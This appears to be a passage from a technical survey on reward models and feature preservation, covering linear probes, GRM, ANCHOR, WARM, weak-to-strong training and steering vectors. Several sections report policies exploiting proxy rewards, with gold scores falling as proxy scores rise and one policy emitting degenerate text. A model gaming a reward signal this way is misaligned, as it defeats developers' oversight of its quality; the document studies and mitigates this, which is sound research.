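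*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) strongly supports the idea that a network can have the right feature but a head that gives it too little weight. The paper studies classifiers that rely on misleading cues. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a network trained on it classifies many birds by their background.

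Kirichenko and colleagues trained one network on bird images in which the background always matched the type of bird. Its accuracy was 38.4% on the worst-classified combination of bird and background. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray, its accuracy on the worst-classified type of bird was 94%. The network had learned to recognize the birds well, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

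To fix this, they discarded the last layer, froze everything else, and fit a new last layer on a small dataset in which every combination of label and cue was equally common. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Worst group" means the combination on which the classifier does worst.

| Dataset | Misleading cue | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
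| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA (hair color) | Gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI (contradiction between sentences) | Negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | Mentions of identity groups | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The average falls because the cue really does help on the common combinations.

Retraining the head only works if the backbone has learned the intended feature. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested domino images, pairing a digit with a car or truck. When the digit predicted the label perfectly during training, even a head fitted to balanced data could not identify the vehicle well. Trivedi and colleagues had more success with their domino images, probably because their backbone was pretrained on ImageNet.

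The balanced data is essential. Hill and colleagues varied the balance of both the original training set and the retraining data, and found that retraining the last layer helped substantially only when the new data was better balanced than the old. Some researchers had earlier reported gains from retraining on data as unbalanced as the original set. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and found that it could raise worst-group accuracy but that the classifier remained susceptible to misleading cues.

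In those experiments, developers knew the cue and could label it, but people who collect preferences rarely know every property that might stand in for the one they care about.

### Reading judgments from a small language model

Xie and colleagues applied a head trained on frozen features to a task closer to human feedback, judging whether a response satisfies a written criterion. A rubric lists several such criteria with weights, and the response's reward is the weighted average of the judgments. For a physics answer, one criterion might require the correct formula and another might require consistent units.

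The experiments used Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Judgments came from several methods, including having the model write yes or no and training a linear probe on the frozen model's hidden state at the last token. The main test set had 300 science questions, each with a reference answer and an answer from a Qwen3 model. The score is macro-F1, which averages accuracy-like scores for the "satisfied" and "not satisfied" labels, so a judge that always answers yes can't score above 0.5.

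| Model size | Written verdict | Written verdict after fine-tuning | Probe | Probe after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.413 | 0.607 | 0.793 | 0.796 |
| 1.7B | 0.443 | 0.708 | 0.835 | 0.828 |
| 4B | 0.496 | 0.673 | 0.851 | 0.845 |
| 8B | 0.609 | 0.642 | 0.864 | 0.861 |

Comparing 0.443 with 0.835 favors the probe, because it was trained on labels and the written verdicts were produced without any. But models fine-tuned on the same labels still produced written verdicts that scored well below the probes. Fine-tuning the backbone before fitting the probe made almost no difference at any model size, so the hidden states evidently already contained the relevant information. In their written verdicts, the small models erred mostly by marking unmet criteria as met. For example, one question was which process releases energy in stars, and the response named hydrogen fusion without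 explaining that mass becomes energy. The 1.7B model's written verdict marked a criterion requiring that explanation as met, while the probe classified it as unmet.

On a second set of general questions, however, the fine-tuned 1.7B model's written verdicts were more accurate than the probe on the original model (90.2% vs. 87.5%).

Some of the probe's success may come from shallow cues. A probe on the first layer of the 1.7B model, where little processing has happened, scored 0.738. Since half the answers were references and half came from one model, recognizing the source might predict many of the labels. Xie and colleagues tested for this kind of weakness by adding answers from two other model families, Mistral and OLMo, without retraining the probe. The probe's score fell to 0.741, while the written verdicts scored 0.394. Half of this larger test set still consisted of the original answers,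 so the drop on the new answers was probably bigger.

### The probe as a reward

Xie and colleagues then used each judge as the reward for training a 4B Qwen3 policy on 1,600 science questions. The training method, GRPO, generated four responses to each prompt and made those that scored above the group's average more likely. Fitting a probe to serve as the reward took 500 labeled responses, which cost about $2.43. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the final policies on 100 held-out questions.

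| Reward | Judge's macro-F1 | Policy's final score |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 0.232 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B written verdict | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The 1.7B probe produced the best policy, and the 8B written judge needed 10.7 times as much judging time. Each result comes from a single training run, and the confidence intervals for 0.643 and 0.594 overlap considerably. There is therefore good evidence that the small probe needs much less judging time, but weaker evidence that it trains a better policy.

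The 8B probe was the most accurate but produced the worst trained policy. In a sample taken late in training, it gave nearly every response a reward of almost exactly 1. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of responses, so it had almost nothing to learn from. One policy trained with this probe produced a response full of repeated formatting fragments, which GPT-4o scored at zero. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) describes the same problem with a probe that rewards generated training tasks. Such a probe can classify held-out examples well and still provide almost no signal if it scores all of the policy's current outputs alike.

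The policy trained with the 1.7B probe improved from 33.5% to 38.8% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions that the training did not use. A probe trained only on science criteria also transferred to medical ones, scoring 0.718, compared with 0.782 for a probe trained on medical criteria. So the probe had learned something more general than science grading, though science and medicine are fairly similar fields and both rubrics have the same format.

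GPT-4o produced all the training labels, so these probes learned to predict its judgments. It also graded the final policies, so any systematic error it makes would affect both the reward and the evaluation. Two checks against human judgment are reassuring. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of answers, members of the research team preferred the trained policy 72 times and the original policy 6 times. On the general questions, a human annotator agreed with 90.9% of GPT-4o's labels, weighted by importance. Most disagreements involved softer qualities such as completeness and clarity, so the labels were least reliable on qualities that human feedback is often meant to capture.

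### Choosing the layer

Li and colleagues trained linear heads on frozen vision-language models and found that the last layer never provided the best features.

| Backbone | Layers | Best layer, counted down from the last |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 28 | 4 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 36 | 6 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 36 | 12 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 64 | 12 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 40 | 12 |

For the 4B model, using the best layer instead of the last raised accuracy by 5.8 points. Image generators show a similar pattern. *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) predicted human preferences between images from the frozen layers of a 38-layer generator. Accuracy rose from 58.7% at the first layer to 72.0% about two-thirds of the way through, then declined. A likely reason is that the final layers prepare the model's output and discard information the output doesn't need.

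The choice of layer doesn't always matter this much. In Xie and colleagues' 1.7B model, the score rose until layer 16 of 28 and then stayed roughly level, and the last layer did as well as layer 16. Searching over layers takes little compute, because a single pass through the model produces the hidden states for all of them. But the search uses labeled data, so a benchmark used to choose the layer is no longer an independent test. Li and colleagues therefore treated their benchmark as development data.

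### The comparisons determine what the head learns

Li and colleagues trained their main heads on captions from the web, not human preferences. They made a slightly altered, worse version of each caption, for example by changing "a red fence" to "a blue fence", and trained the head to score the original higher. Because the author, the style and usually the length stay the same, the difference vector mostly reflects whether the caption is true of the image. On VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of preferences between responses about images, the 32B model's head was 72.4% accurate, compared with a published 65.8% for GPT-4o.

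They then split the altered captions into two sets, according to how much the change affected the score from CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. Two heads, each trained on one set, scored almost the same on the development benchmark (59.7% and 60.3%) but had learned different standards. On VL-RewardBench, the first scored 72.0% at spotting hallucinations (claims about things that aren't in the image) and 63.4% on reasoning, while the second scored 78.4% and 56.8%.

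In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a head to prefer human-written captions over model-written captions of the same images. The head scored 36.0% on the development benchmark, where guessing gives 50%, and when it chose among 16 captions, its picks contained more hallucinations than random picks would. Human and model captions differ in many ways besides accuracy. The head had learned to recognize human authorship, so it was no use on the benchmark, where a model wrote both responses.

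Even the carefully altered captions did not fully control for length. About two-thirds of the changes preserved length exactly, but the training loss also compared each caption with altered captions of other images, which differ in length. Nothing in the objective forced the head to ignore these differences. In one benchmark category where length strongly predicts the answer, the 2B model's head scored 99.8% and the 8B model's head 18.7%. The 2B head favored shorter responses and the 8B head longer ones, even though both learned from the same kind of comparisons. So when the comparisons don't control for a property, the head can give it positive or negative weight, depending on the backbone.

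### Where frozen features fall short

Li and colleagues tested how well a head trained on frozen features handles ordinary preference pairs, in which the two responses differ in many ways at once. They used 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a dataset of AI-generated preferences between responses about images, and repeated the training with the backbone unfrozen. All three rows are for the 2B model, and the numbers are accuracies in percent.

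| Training pairs | Backbone | Held-out pairs of the same kind | Development benchmark, all categories | Same, five main categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered captions | Frozen | 92 | 68.2 | 58.4 |
| RLAIF-V | Frozen | 55.1 | 57.7 | 54.4 |
| RLAIF-V | Trained | 63.7 | 68.6 | 61.3 |

Unfreezing the backbone added 11 points overall and 7 points in the last column, which is the better guide because it leaves out the category that rewards a preference for shorter or longer responses. The frozen head's main problem was that training did not find one direction in the hidden states that explained these preferences. Distribution shift was not the main problem, because the head was barely better than chance even on new pairs from its own training source. With the same pairs, the larger frozen 4B model did better, reaching 59.8% in the main categories.

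Yang and colleagues found the same with human preferences between generated images. Training the whole backbone instead of only a head raised accuracy by 5.3 to 9.5 points on four benchmarks. A frozen backbone with 8.1 billion parameters did about as well as a fully trained one with 2.5 billion. But their training data included examples from the sources of all four benchmarks, so these gains are largely in-distribution, where the theory of Kumar and colleagues also predicts that fine-tuning will do better. The results don't show whether training the whole backbone or only a head would work better on unfamiliar inputs.

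### Retraining the head on the policy's own errors

A head trained on altered captions can usually tell an original from its altered copy. In best-of-n sampling, the head must instead pick the most truthful of 16 captions written by the policy. Across Li and colleagues' four captioning tests, an average of 37% of the policy's default captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image. When the 8B model's head chose among 16 captions, 40% of the chosen captions did. Perfect choices would have lowered this to 8%.

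They therefore kept the method and changed the comparisons. The policy generated several answers to each prompt, an automatic checker marked which were correct, and they trained a new head on 3,462 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. When this head chose the answers, the rate fell to 32%. It also fell by about 4 points on a set of captioning prompts excluded from the head's training. The new head scored only 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 67.9% for the 2B head it replaced, so selecting by benchmark accuracy would have favored the head that was worse at this task.

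The captioning labels and the evaluation both relied on the same check for absent objects, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of error. The gain also came from a single round of retraining. Training a policy against the new head would change its captions, and probably its mistakes, so the developers would have to collect comparisons again.

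## Fine-tuning a whole reward model while protecting its features

A head on frozen features can't learn a standard that the backbone doesn't represent, so developers usually train the backbone too. They typically add a reward head with random weights to a pretrained or instruction-tuned language model and train the two together on preference pairs. According to Kumar and colleagues' theorem, fine-tuning distorts features when the head starts far from its correct value, as a random head does.

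### What a random head does to the backbone

Let p be the probability that the reward model currently assigns to the wrong preference on some pair. If the hidden states could move freely, a gradient step of size η on the Bradley–Terry loss would change them by

+ηp w for the chosen response and −ηp w for the rejected one,

where w is the head's weight vector. In practice the backbone's weights change and the hidden states follow as best they can, but the pressure on them always points along w. If w is random, so is the direction of that pressure.

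Suppose the random head in the ibuprofen example is (0.3, −0.4) for care and manner. It scores the careful answer −0.05 and the curt one 0.02, so p is about 0.52. The step lowers the careful answer's manner entry and raises the curt one's, even though the careful answer is more polite. Meanwhile, the head's weights move along (0.7, 0.7), so its weight on manner soon turns positive. By then, training has changed how the backbone represents politeness in medical answers, but may not have changed how it represents politeness in legal ones.

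The theorem also requires a large distribution shift and good pretrained features. Unfamiliar prompts and a changing policy can cause such a shift, but whether a language model's features are good enough for human preferences is an empirical question. Because the theorem covers a linear network with squared error, it gives a reason to doubt the standard recipe but doesn't prove anything about it.

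### Keeping the language-model head

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, proposed an early remedy called GRM. It keeps the original output head next to the new reward head, and both read the same hidden states. Training minimizes

(1 − α) × reward loss + α × text loss,

with α = 0.01 by default. The text loss that worked best is a variant of the supervised one,

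−log σ(β log π(chosen response)), with β = 0.1,

where π is the probability that the output head gives the whole response. For a response with log probability −100, this comes to 10.00005, so on long responses it is practically the ordinary supervised loss multiplied by 0.1. The hidden states may move, but the output head must still be able to predict the chosen response from them. That discourages training from discarding information that only text generation needs.

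Yang and colleagues derived this loss from a contest between the reward model and a policy that exploits it. For a given reward r, the policy that scores highest under a KL penalty of strength β is proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β), where π_ref is the reference model. Substituting this policy into the contest's objective gives the reward loss plus two text losses, a supervised one and the one used in direct preference optimization (DPO). They then replaced the policy with the separate output head, which is connected to the reward only through the shared hidden states. The derivation therefore explains the form of the loss but does not guarantee that the reward model resists exploitation.

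They trained reward models based on Gemma 2B, using LoRA, on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference datasets. They tested out-of-distribution accuracy on HHH-Alignment (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) and MT-Bench (human judgments of chatbot answers). The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training pairs | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
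| 8,000 | Frozen backbone | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Ordinary | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

GRM trained on 8,000 pairs slightly outperformed the ordinary reward model trained on 40,000. The choice of text loss mattered when data was limited. With 40,000 pairs, GRM with the DPO loss reached only 71.6% accuracy on HHH-Alignment, barely above the ordinary reward model. With 400,000 pairs, all the text losses did about equally well.

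### Why freezing did worst

With 40,000 or 400,000 pairs, the model with the frozen backbone came last on every test, the opposite of what Kumar and colleagues found with images. Its features are probably the main reason. Fifty times as much data raised its in-distribution accuracy by only 1.6 points, so a shortage of comparisons wasn't holding it back. The head wasn't too simple either, since it was nonlinear. If the head read the final hidden state, as reward heads normally do, it might have done better with an earlier layer.

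The size of the dataset matters too. With 8,000 pairs, the frozen backbone beat the ordinary reward model by 3.7 points on HHH-Alignment and matched it on MT-Bench, despite being 3.9 points worse in-distribution. Feature distortion predicts this pattern. Unified-Feedback is also broad, so 400,000 pairs from it probably leave few relevant directions untouched, in which case the theorem's assumption of a large shift no longer holds. However, the results have no error bars, and the evidence for the reversal comes mainly from one small dataset and one test.

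Developers can also freeze the backbone after training the reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) trains a reward model in the usual way, then updates only its head during reinforcement learning, partly to save computation. The frozen features have already adapted to preferences, so the poor results of Yang and colleagues' frozen baseline don't apply to this model.

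### GRM under a wider test and under optimization

GRM's default reward head has a hidden layer and the ordinary reward model's doesn't, which makes the table's comparison slightly unfair. Yang and colleagues removed this difference by testing GRM with a linear head on RewardBench, a benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning. This version raised the average score of a Mistral 7B reward model from 76.3 to 79.5 when trained on 400,000 pairs, and from 68.2 to 78.3 when trained on 40,000.

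More than half of the second gain came from the reasoning category, where accuracy rose from 57.9% to 82.5%. Scores in that category varied widely between methods. Label smoothing, which only discourages overconfident predictions, reached 79.7%, while adding a margin to the loss gave 43.6%. The whole ten-point gain therefore shouldn't be credited to better-preserved features.

For the optimization tests, Yang and colleagues used a 7B reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback in place of human judges. This "gold" model labeled 20,000 pairs, which they used to train proxy reward models of the same size or smaller. They then optimized against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

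The best-of-n tests used values of n up to 405. With the 7B proxies, gold scores for the ordinary reward model's choices stopped improving at around 150 responses and then fell, although their proxy scores kept rising. The ordinary model ended about 0.5 above the starting point, while GRM ended at about 1.5. The differences were larger in reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm. Gold scores under the ordinary reward models began to fall early in training, while under GRM they rose along with the proxy scores. GRM also still performed well when a quarter of the training labels were flipped.

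These PPO runs had no KL penalty, so the policy could drift further than developers would normally allow. That makes GRM's stability more impressive, but the runs don't show how much GRM would help when used with a well-chosen penalty. Since the gold model learned from the same collection of datasets, a policy that exploited an error common to both models would also look like a success.

### Penalizing movement of the hidden states

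A more direct way to protect features is to penalize changes to them. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, do this with a method called ANCHOR. They keep a frozen copy of the pretrained model, run it on the same responses, and minimize

preference loss + λ × D,

where D is the average squared difference between the two models' final hidden states over the tokens of both responses. The frozen copy makes training about 14% slower, and developers can discard it afterwards.

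Their experiments concern *weak-to-strong* training, a stand-in for the situation in which people have to supervise a model more capable than they are:

1. Split a preference dataset in half and train a small reward model, the teacher, on the original labels of one half.
2. Have the teacher label the other half with probabilities, such as 0.7 for response A.
3. Train a large reward model, the student, to match those probabilities without seeing any original labels.
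4. Test teacher and student on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on other datasets about the same broad value.

Le and colleagues used three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets. The teachers had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and the students had 8 billion. They compared each student with its teacher using three measures. The *raw gain* is the difference in accuracy on the source dataset, and the *absolute OOD gain* is the difference on another dataset. The *net transfer score* is the absolute OOD gain minus any accuracy the student lost on the source dataset.

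The net score matters when judging SEAM, a competing method in which the strong model writes out reasons based on principles and the weak model then picks the labels. With Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset, SEAM's student gained 9.95 points over its teacher on Anthropic Helpful but lost 15.67 on HelpSteer3, for a net score of −5.72.

The table gives accuracies for reward models trained on HelpSteer3. "Plain student" means one trained on the teacher's labels without ANCHOR.

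| Models | Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Teacher | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| Llama | Plain student | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Llama | ANCHOR student | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| Llama | Large model, original labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Qwen | Teacher | 75.7 | 59.4 | 67.4 |
| Qwen | Plain student | 72.7 | 59.4 | 67.6 |
| Qwen | ANCHOR student | 76.1 | 56.8 | 72.1 |
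| Qwen | Large model, original labels | 79.2 | 58.4 | 71.9 |

Across all datasets and both model families, ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other methods. This count overstates its advantage because it includes each of ANCHOR's OOD results twice, once as absolute OOD gain and once as net transfer score. The two scores are always equal for ANCHOR because its students never fell below their teachers on the source dataset. On accuracy alone, ANCHOR came first in about 11 of 24 OOD tests, SEAM in 7 and plain training in 4. ANCHOR beat plain training by an average of 0.9 points on OOD data. The 6.7-point gain for Llama on Anthropic Helpful is far from typical.

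In a small best-of-4 test on UltraFeedback, reward models trained with ANCHOR picked the top response about 2.2 percentage points more often than those trained without it. Le and colleagues did not train any policies against these reward models.

### The transfer that still failed

On Anthropic Helpful, the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 with ANCHOR scored 2.6 points below its teacher and also scored below the plain student. Weak labels can't fully explain this, because the large model trained on original labels also scored below the small teacher. Making the anchor a hundred times stronger lowered accuracy further, from 56.8% to 54.3%.

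The two datasets may reward different things. HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens and its preferred responses 389, compared with 162 and 56 for Anthropic Helpful. Different people also judged the responses, under different instructions. The results for SEAM's student support this reading, since it scored 67.6% on Anthropic Helpful, 8 points above the teacher, after losing more than 11 points on HelpSteer3. If a model gets better at predicting one group's preferences as it gets worse at predicting another's, preserving the backbone won't reconcile the two, and someone has to decide which group's standard the reward model should learn.

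This problem also does much more damage than weak labels. Le and colleagues compared each student with a large model trained on the test dataset's original labels. On OOD data, ANCHOR's students scored 5.45 points lower than this model on average. Large models trained on the source dataset's original labels scored 5.22 points lower, so the teacher's mistakes account for only the other 0.23 points of ANCHOR's gap.

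### Starting from a probed head and averaging weights

LP-FT avoids the random head altogether by fitting a probe first. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, built this into a method for making reward models harder to exploit. They fitted a linear head on the frozen backbone, then fine-tuned several copies of the whole reward model from that head. The copies saw the data in different orders and used slightly different settings and starting checkpoints. Finally, they averaged the copies' weights into a single reward model:

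φ = (φ₁ + … + φ_M) / M

Averaging the copies' weights works because the copies come from the same pretrained model and stay close to it. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense. Ramé and colleagues chose the probed head to help keep the copies close to the pretrained model.

In a simplified model of how this differs from averaging the copies' scores, each run learns a given feature with probability p. With many runs, averaging scores gives the feature influence proportional to p, while averaging weights gives it influence proportional to p², because the feature has strength p in both the averaged backbone and the averaged head, and the two multiply. A feature that 90% of runs learn and one that 20% learn have influence of 0.9 and 0.2 when the scores are averaged, but 0.81 and 0.04 when the weights are. Quirks of a single run, such as memorized labeling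 errors, mostly disappear. A cue that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full influence either way. Ramé and colleagues give response length as an example, and manner in the ibuprofen data would be another.

The WARM paper tested its method on summaries of Reddit posts, with a large language model supplying the preferences. Averaging the weights of two reward models raised accuracy on summaries from new policies by less than a percentage point. The effect on reinforcement learning was much bigger. The best policy trained against an average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against the best single one. The same language model that labeled the training pairs also judged these comparisons, so the win rate measures agreement with that model's preferences rather than people's. With enough training, the quality of policies trained with WARM also collapsed,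 as scored by a separate, larger reward model. Averaging more reward models delayed the collapse, but peak quality was no higher with ten than with six.

Ramé and colleagues did not report a version with a random head, so their results don't show how much the probe contributed. Li and colleagues compared a fresh reward head with one that continued from an earlier probe. For their 2B model, the two scored within 0.3 points of each other. For the 4B model, the continued head scored 7 points higher because 2,400 pairs were too few for training to reach the optimum. Starting closer to the optimum could give a reward model this advantage even if its features never changed.

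### Changing fewer weights, or changing the data

Using LoRA, training fewer layers, and merging the fine-tuned model with the original are ways to limit change that take less compute. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, tested all three on reward models for image generators. These models should recognize whether a picture matches its prompt, for example whether it contains four stop signs. To test this separately from taste, they checked whether the reward model scored a correct caption above an incorrect one for the same image. They started from a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3 vision-language model and trained on about 120,000 human preferences between images.

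| Reward model | Preference accuracy | Visual understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, probability of answering "Yes" | 55.3 | 85.4 |
| Trained on preferences | 66.3 | 78.4 |
| Trained on preferences and caption pairs | 66.3 | 85.3 |

Ordinary preference training, which updated the last nine layers, lowered visual understanding by 7 points. Rank-8 LoRA reduced this loss slightly but lowered preference accuracy. Rank-2 LoRA and training only the last four layers each preserved slightly more visual understanding and lost slightly more preference accuracy, but none of these methods came close to the original model's visual understanding. Early checkpoints scored lower on visual understanding than later ones, which rules out simple overfitting. This pattern is consistent with a randomly initialized head damaging the features at the start of training, but a barely trained head would also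 score captions badly.

Su and colleagues tested merging by training the head first, then the backbone, and mixing the fine-tuned backbone with the original in various proportions. No mixture beat the fine-tuned model on preferences, and visual understanding was worse than linear interpolation between the two backbones' scores would predict, especially when the mixture was mostly the original. This is likely because the head came from the fine-tuned model and no longer fit the mixed backbone's features. Similarly, when Le and colleagues shrank a LoRA update to a quarter of its size, accuracy on the source dataset dropped to 22 points below the teacher's.

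The most informative variant had no new head. Its reward was the model's own probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether an image matched its prompt, and training adjusted that probability to fit the preferences. Visual understanding stayed close to the original level, but preference accuracy was about 2 points lower than with a reward head. The loss may explain some of that deficit. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so this reward model could never assign a preference more than 73% probability. It is unclear whether understanding was preserved because there was no randomly initialized head or because the bounded reward limited training.

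Su and colleagues finally succeeded by changing the data. They turned existing visual datasets into about 37,000 pairs that share an image but differ in the caption, much like the altered captions of Li and colleagues, and mixed them with the preferences. Because both halves of a pair have the same image, its appeal cancels out. Average visual understanding returned to 85.3% with no loss of preference accuracy. When the new reward model chose among 50 images from the generator SD-Turbo, 64.5% of its choices satisfied difficult prompts, compared with 62.4% for the next best reward model.

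The average doesn't show that the model got better at some skills and worse at others. On one counting test, accuracy rose from the original model's 60.4% to 71.7%. On one test of spatial relations, it fell from 87.3% to 74.5%, which is lower even than after training on preferences alone. The caption pairs taught the reward model certain skills, and describing this as preserving its original skills would be misleading.

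### Was distortion the cause?

GRM, ANCHOR and the caption pairs all train the model to keep information that the preference pairs alone don't require. WARM's starting point has a milder version of this effect, and averaging the runs then removes what only a few of them learned. If ordinary reward models generalize badly because their features get distorted, all four methods should help. But they should also help if the cause is noisy labels, overfitting or a shortcut in the data, because almost any restraint on training reduces their effects too.

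Comparing in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) gains can help tell the explanations apart, because distortion should mainly hurt OOD accuracy. GRM's results fit this well. With 400,000 pairs, it gained 1.1 points in-distribution, 6.4 on HHH-Alignment and 2.2 on MT-Bench. ANCHOR's results don't fit, because its average advantage over plain training was 1.1 points in-distribution and 0.9 OOD. That looks more like a general improvement in learning from a teacher's noisy labels.

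Measurements of the features are also mixed. ANCHOR's hidden states stayed closer to the pretrained model's than those of plain students, but the strongest anchor, which kept them closest, gave lower accuracy than the weakest one tested. L2-SP, which restrains the weights instead of the hidden states, did better than ANCHOR on UltraFeedback and worse on Anthropic Helpful. Le and colleagues also froze their trained Llama students and fitted new linear probes to the original HelpSteer3 labels. Probes on ANCHOR's features were 4.9 points more accurate than probes on the plain student's on Anthropic Helpful, but only 0.9 points more accurate on UltraFeedback. They did not report the same probe on the untouched backbone, so ANCHOR might have preserved useful features or helped the student learn better ones. They say their experiments don't establish drift as the sole cause.

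The same uncertainty affects the loss of visual understanding, because Su and colleagues measured it through the reward score. A score may not depend on a feature that the backbone still represents well, as was the case with the bird classifiers of Kirichenko and colleagues. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) provides better evidence that preference training can alter the features themselves. It reports that narrow preference training shrinks the separation between sound and harmful responses in a reward model's hidden states, whatever the training pairs contain.

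No study of these remedies reports the most direct test, which would train the same reward model on the same pairs twice, starting once from a random head and once from a probed one. Fitting a fresh head to each trained backbone, using labels from the new distribution, would then show whether training had damaged a feature or the old head had only stopped using it.

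## Learning edits to a model's internal activations

Feedback can also change how the answering model behaves without changing its weights. While the model runs, developers modify its hidden states at some layer, and the later layers work from the modified version. Developers can weaken the edit or switch it off. But a strong edit can produce hidden states unlike any the later layers received in training, which may make the text incoherent.

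### Steering vectors

The simplest edit adds the same vector v to the hidden states at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. To find v, developers usually run the model on responses that show the desired property and on responses that lack it, average the hidden states of each group, and subtract one average from the other. With preference pairs, this gives the average difference between chosen and rejected responses. Developers can also train v by gradient descent until the steered model makes the desired responses more likely.

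For the ibuprofen pair, the difference in (care, manner) is (0.7, 0.7). Suppose the model would give the careless answer to the tenant's question about the dog, with hidden state (0.2, 0.8). At strength 1, the vector moves this state to (0.9, 1.5), which has as much care as the good legal answer but nearly twice as much manner as any answer in the medical data. The vector separates the two medical responses perfectly, but it combines care with manner. Changing α doesn't help, because it scales both entries. As with the head on frozen features, a balanced mix of medical and legal pairs removes manner, leaving (0.7, 0), while 5% legal pairs barely change the vector.

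Real steering vectors have the same weakness. *VSPO* (2026), which uses steering inside reinforcement learning, notes that one vector may affect several attributes and that results depend heavily on the layer, the strength and how developers construct the vector.

### How well steering vectors transfer

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which Tan and colleagues built steering vectors from contrasting examples for many behaviors in two chat models. On a significant portion of inputs, the vector shifted behavior in the direction opposite to the one they intended. This was partly because the models favored certain answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", even when the training data was balanced. Some behaviors were much easier to steer than others, and these were largely the same in both models, so reliability seems to depend more on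 the dataset than on the model.

Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors out-of-distribution by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behavior, and the effects were consistently smaller. The vectors generalized best where developers need them least, in cases where the model already showed the target behavior without steering.

The vector for a trait can also depend on the model's persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracted vectors for the same traits, such as assertiveness, while prompting the model to adopt different personas. The vectors differed between personas, and these differences corresponded to differences in how the model behaved when steered. A vector extracted from the default assistant may therefore work less well when the model adopts a different persona.

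A steering vector can still work after some changes to the model's weights. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Two methods of steering with an honesty vector from the original model reduced that rate to 24.2% and 20.8%. On a separate honesty test, the original model scored 56.3%, the fine-tuned model 46.2%, and the steered versions 79.4% and 74.6%. The vector evidently still made the model more honest after fine-tuning, but this undid only about half of the misalignment.

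Developers who want a model to have several values at once could add several vectors. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), vectors for character traits can be combined by simple arithmetic. But *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that pairs of traits interfered destructively, though only when steering could readily change both. Traits the model already showed by default were more stable.

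### Representation fine-tuning

A steering vector gives the same push to every hidden state. *ReFT* (2024) introduced a family of methods that learn an edit depending on the hidden state it changes. The main one, LoReFT, computes

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

where h has d entries, R and W are r × d matrices, and b has r entries. The rows of R are perpendicular and have length 1, so they pick out r directions. Multiplying both sides by R gives Rh′ = Wh + b. The edit therefore replaces the part of h that lies along those directions with a new value computed from h, and leaves the rest alone.

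Suppose R picks out only care, W is zero and b = 0.9. The edit then sets care to 0.9 in every answer and leaves manner unchanged. A steering vector of (0.7, 0) would also raise the careless answer from 0.2 to 0.9, but it would push an answer already at 0.9 up to 1.6. But LoReFT has to learn R from examples, and the medical pairs alone aren't enough to single out care.

Developers choose which layers and token positions to edit. *ReFT* edits the hidden states of only the first few and last few prompt tokens, so the response changes only indirectly. One edit has 32,772 parameters when r = 4 and hidden states have 4,096 entries. The table compares LoReFT with LoRA.

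| Task | Model | LoRA | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions, average of eight datasets | Llama-3 8B | 80.8 | 86.6 |
| Arithmetic, average of four datasets | LLaMA 7B | 46.9 | 42.6 |
| Following instructions, win rate against an older OpenAI model | Llama-2 7B | 81.5 | 85.6 |

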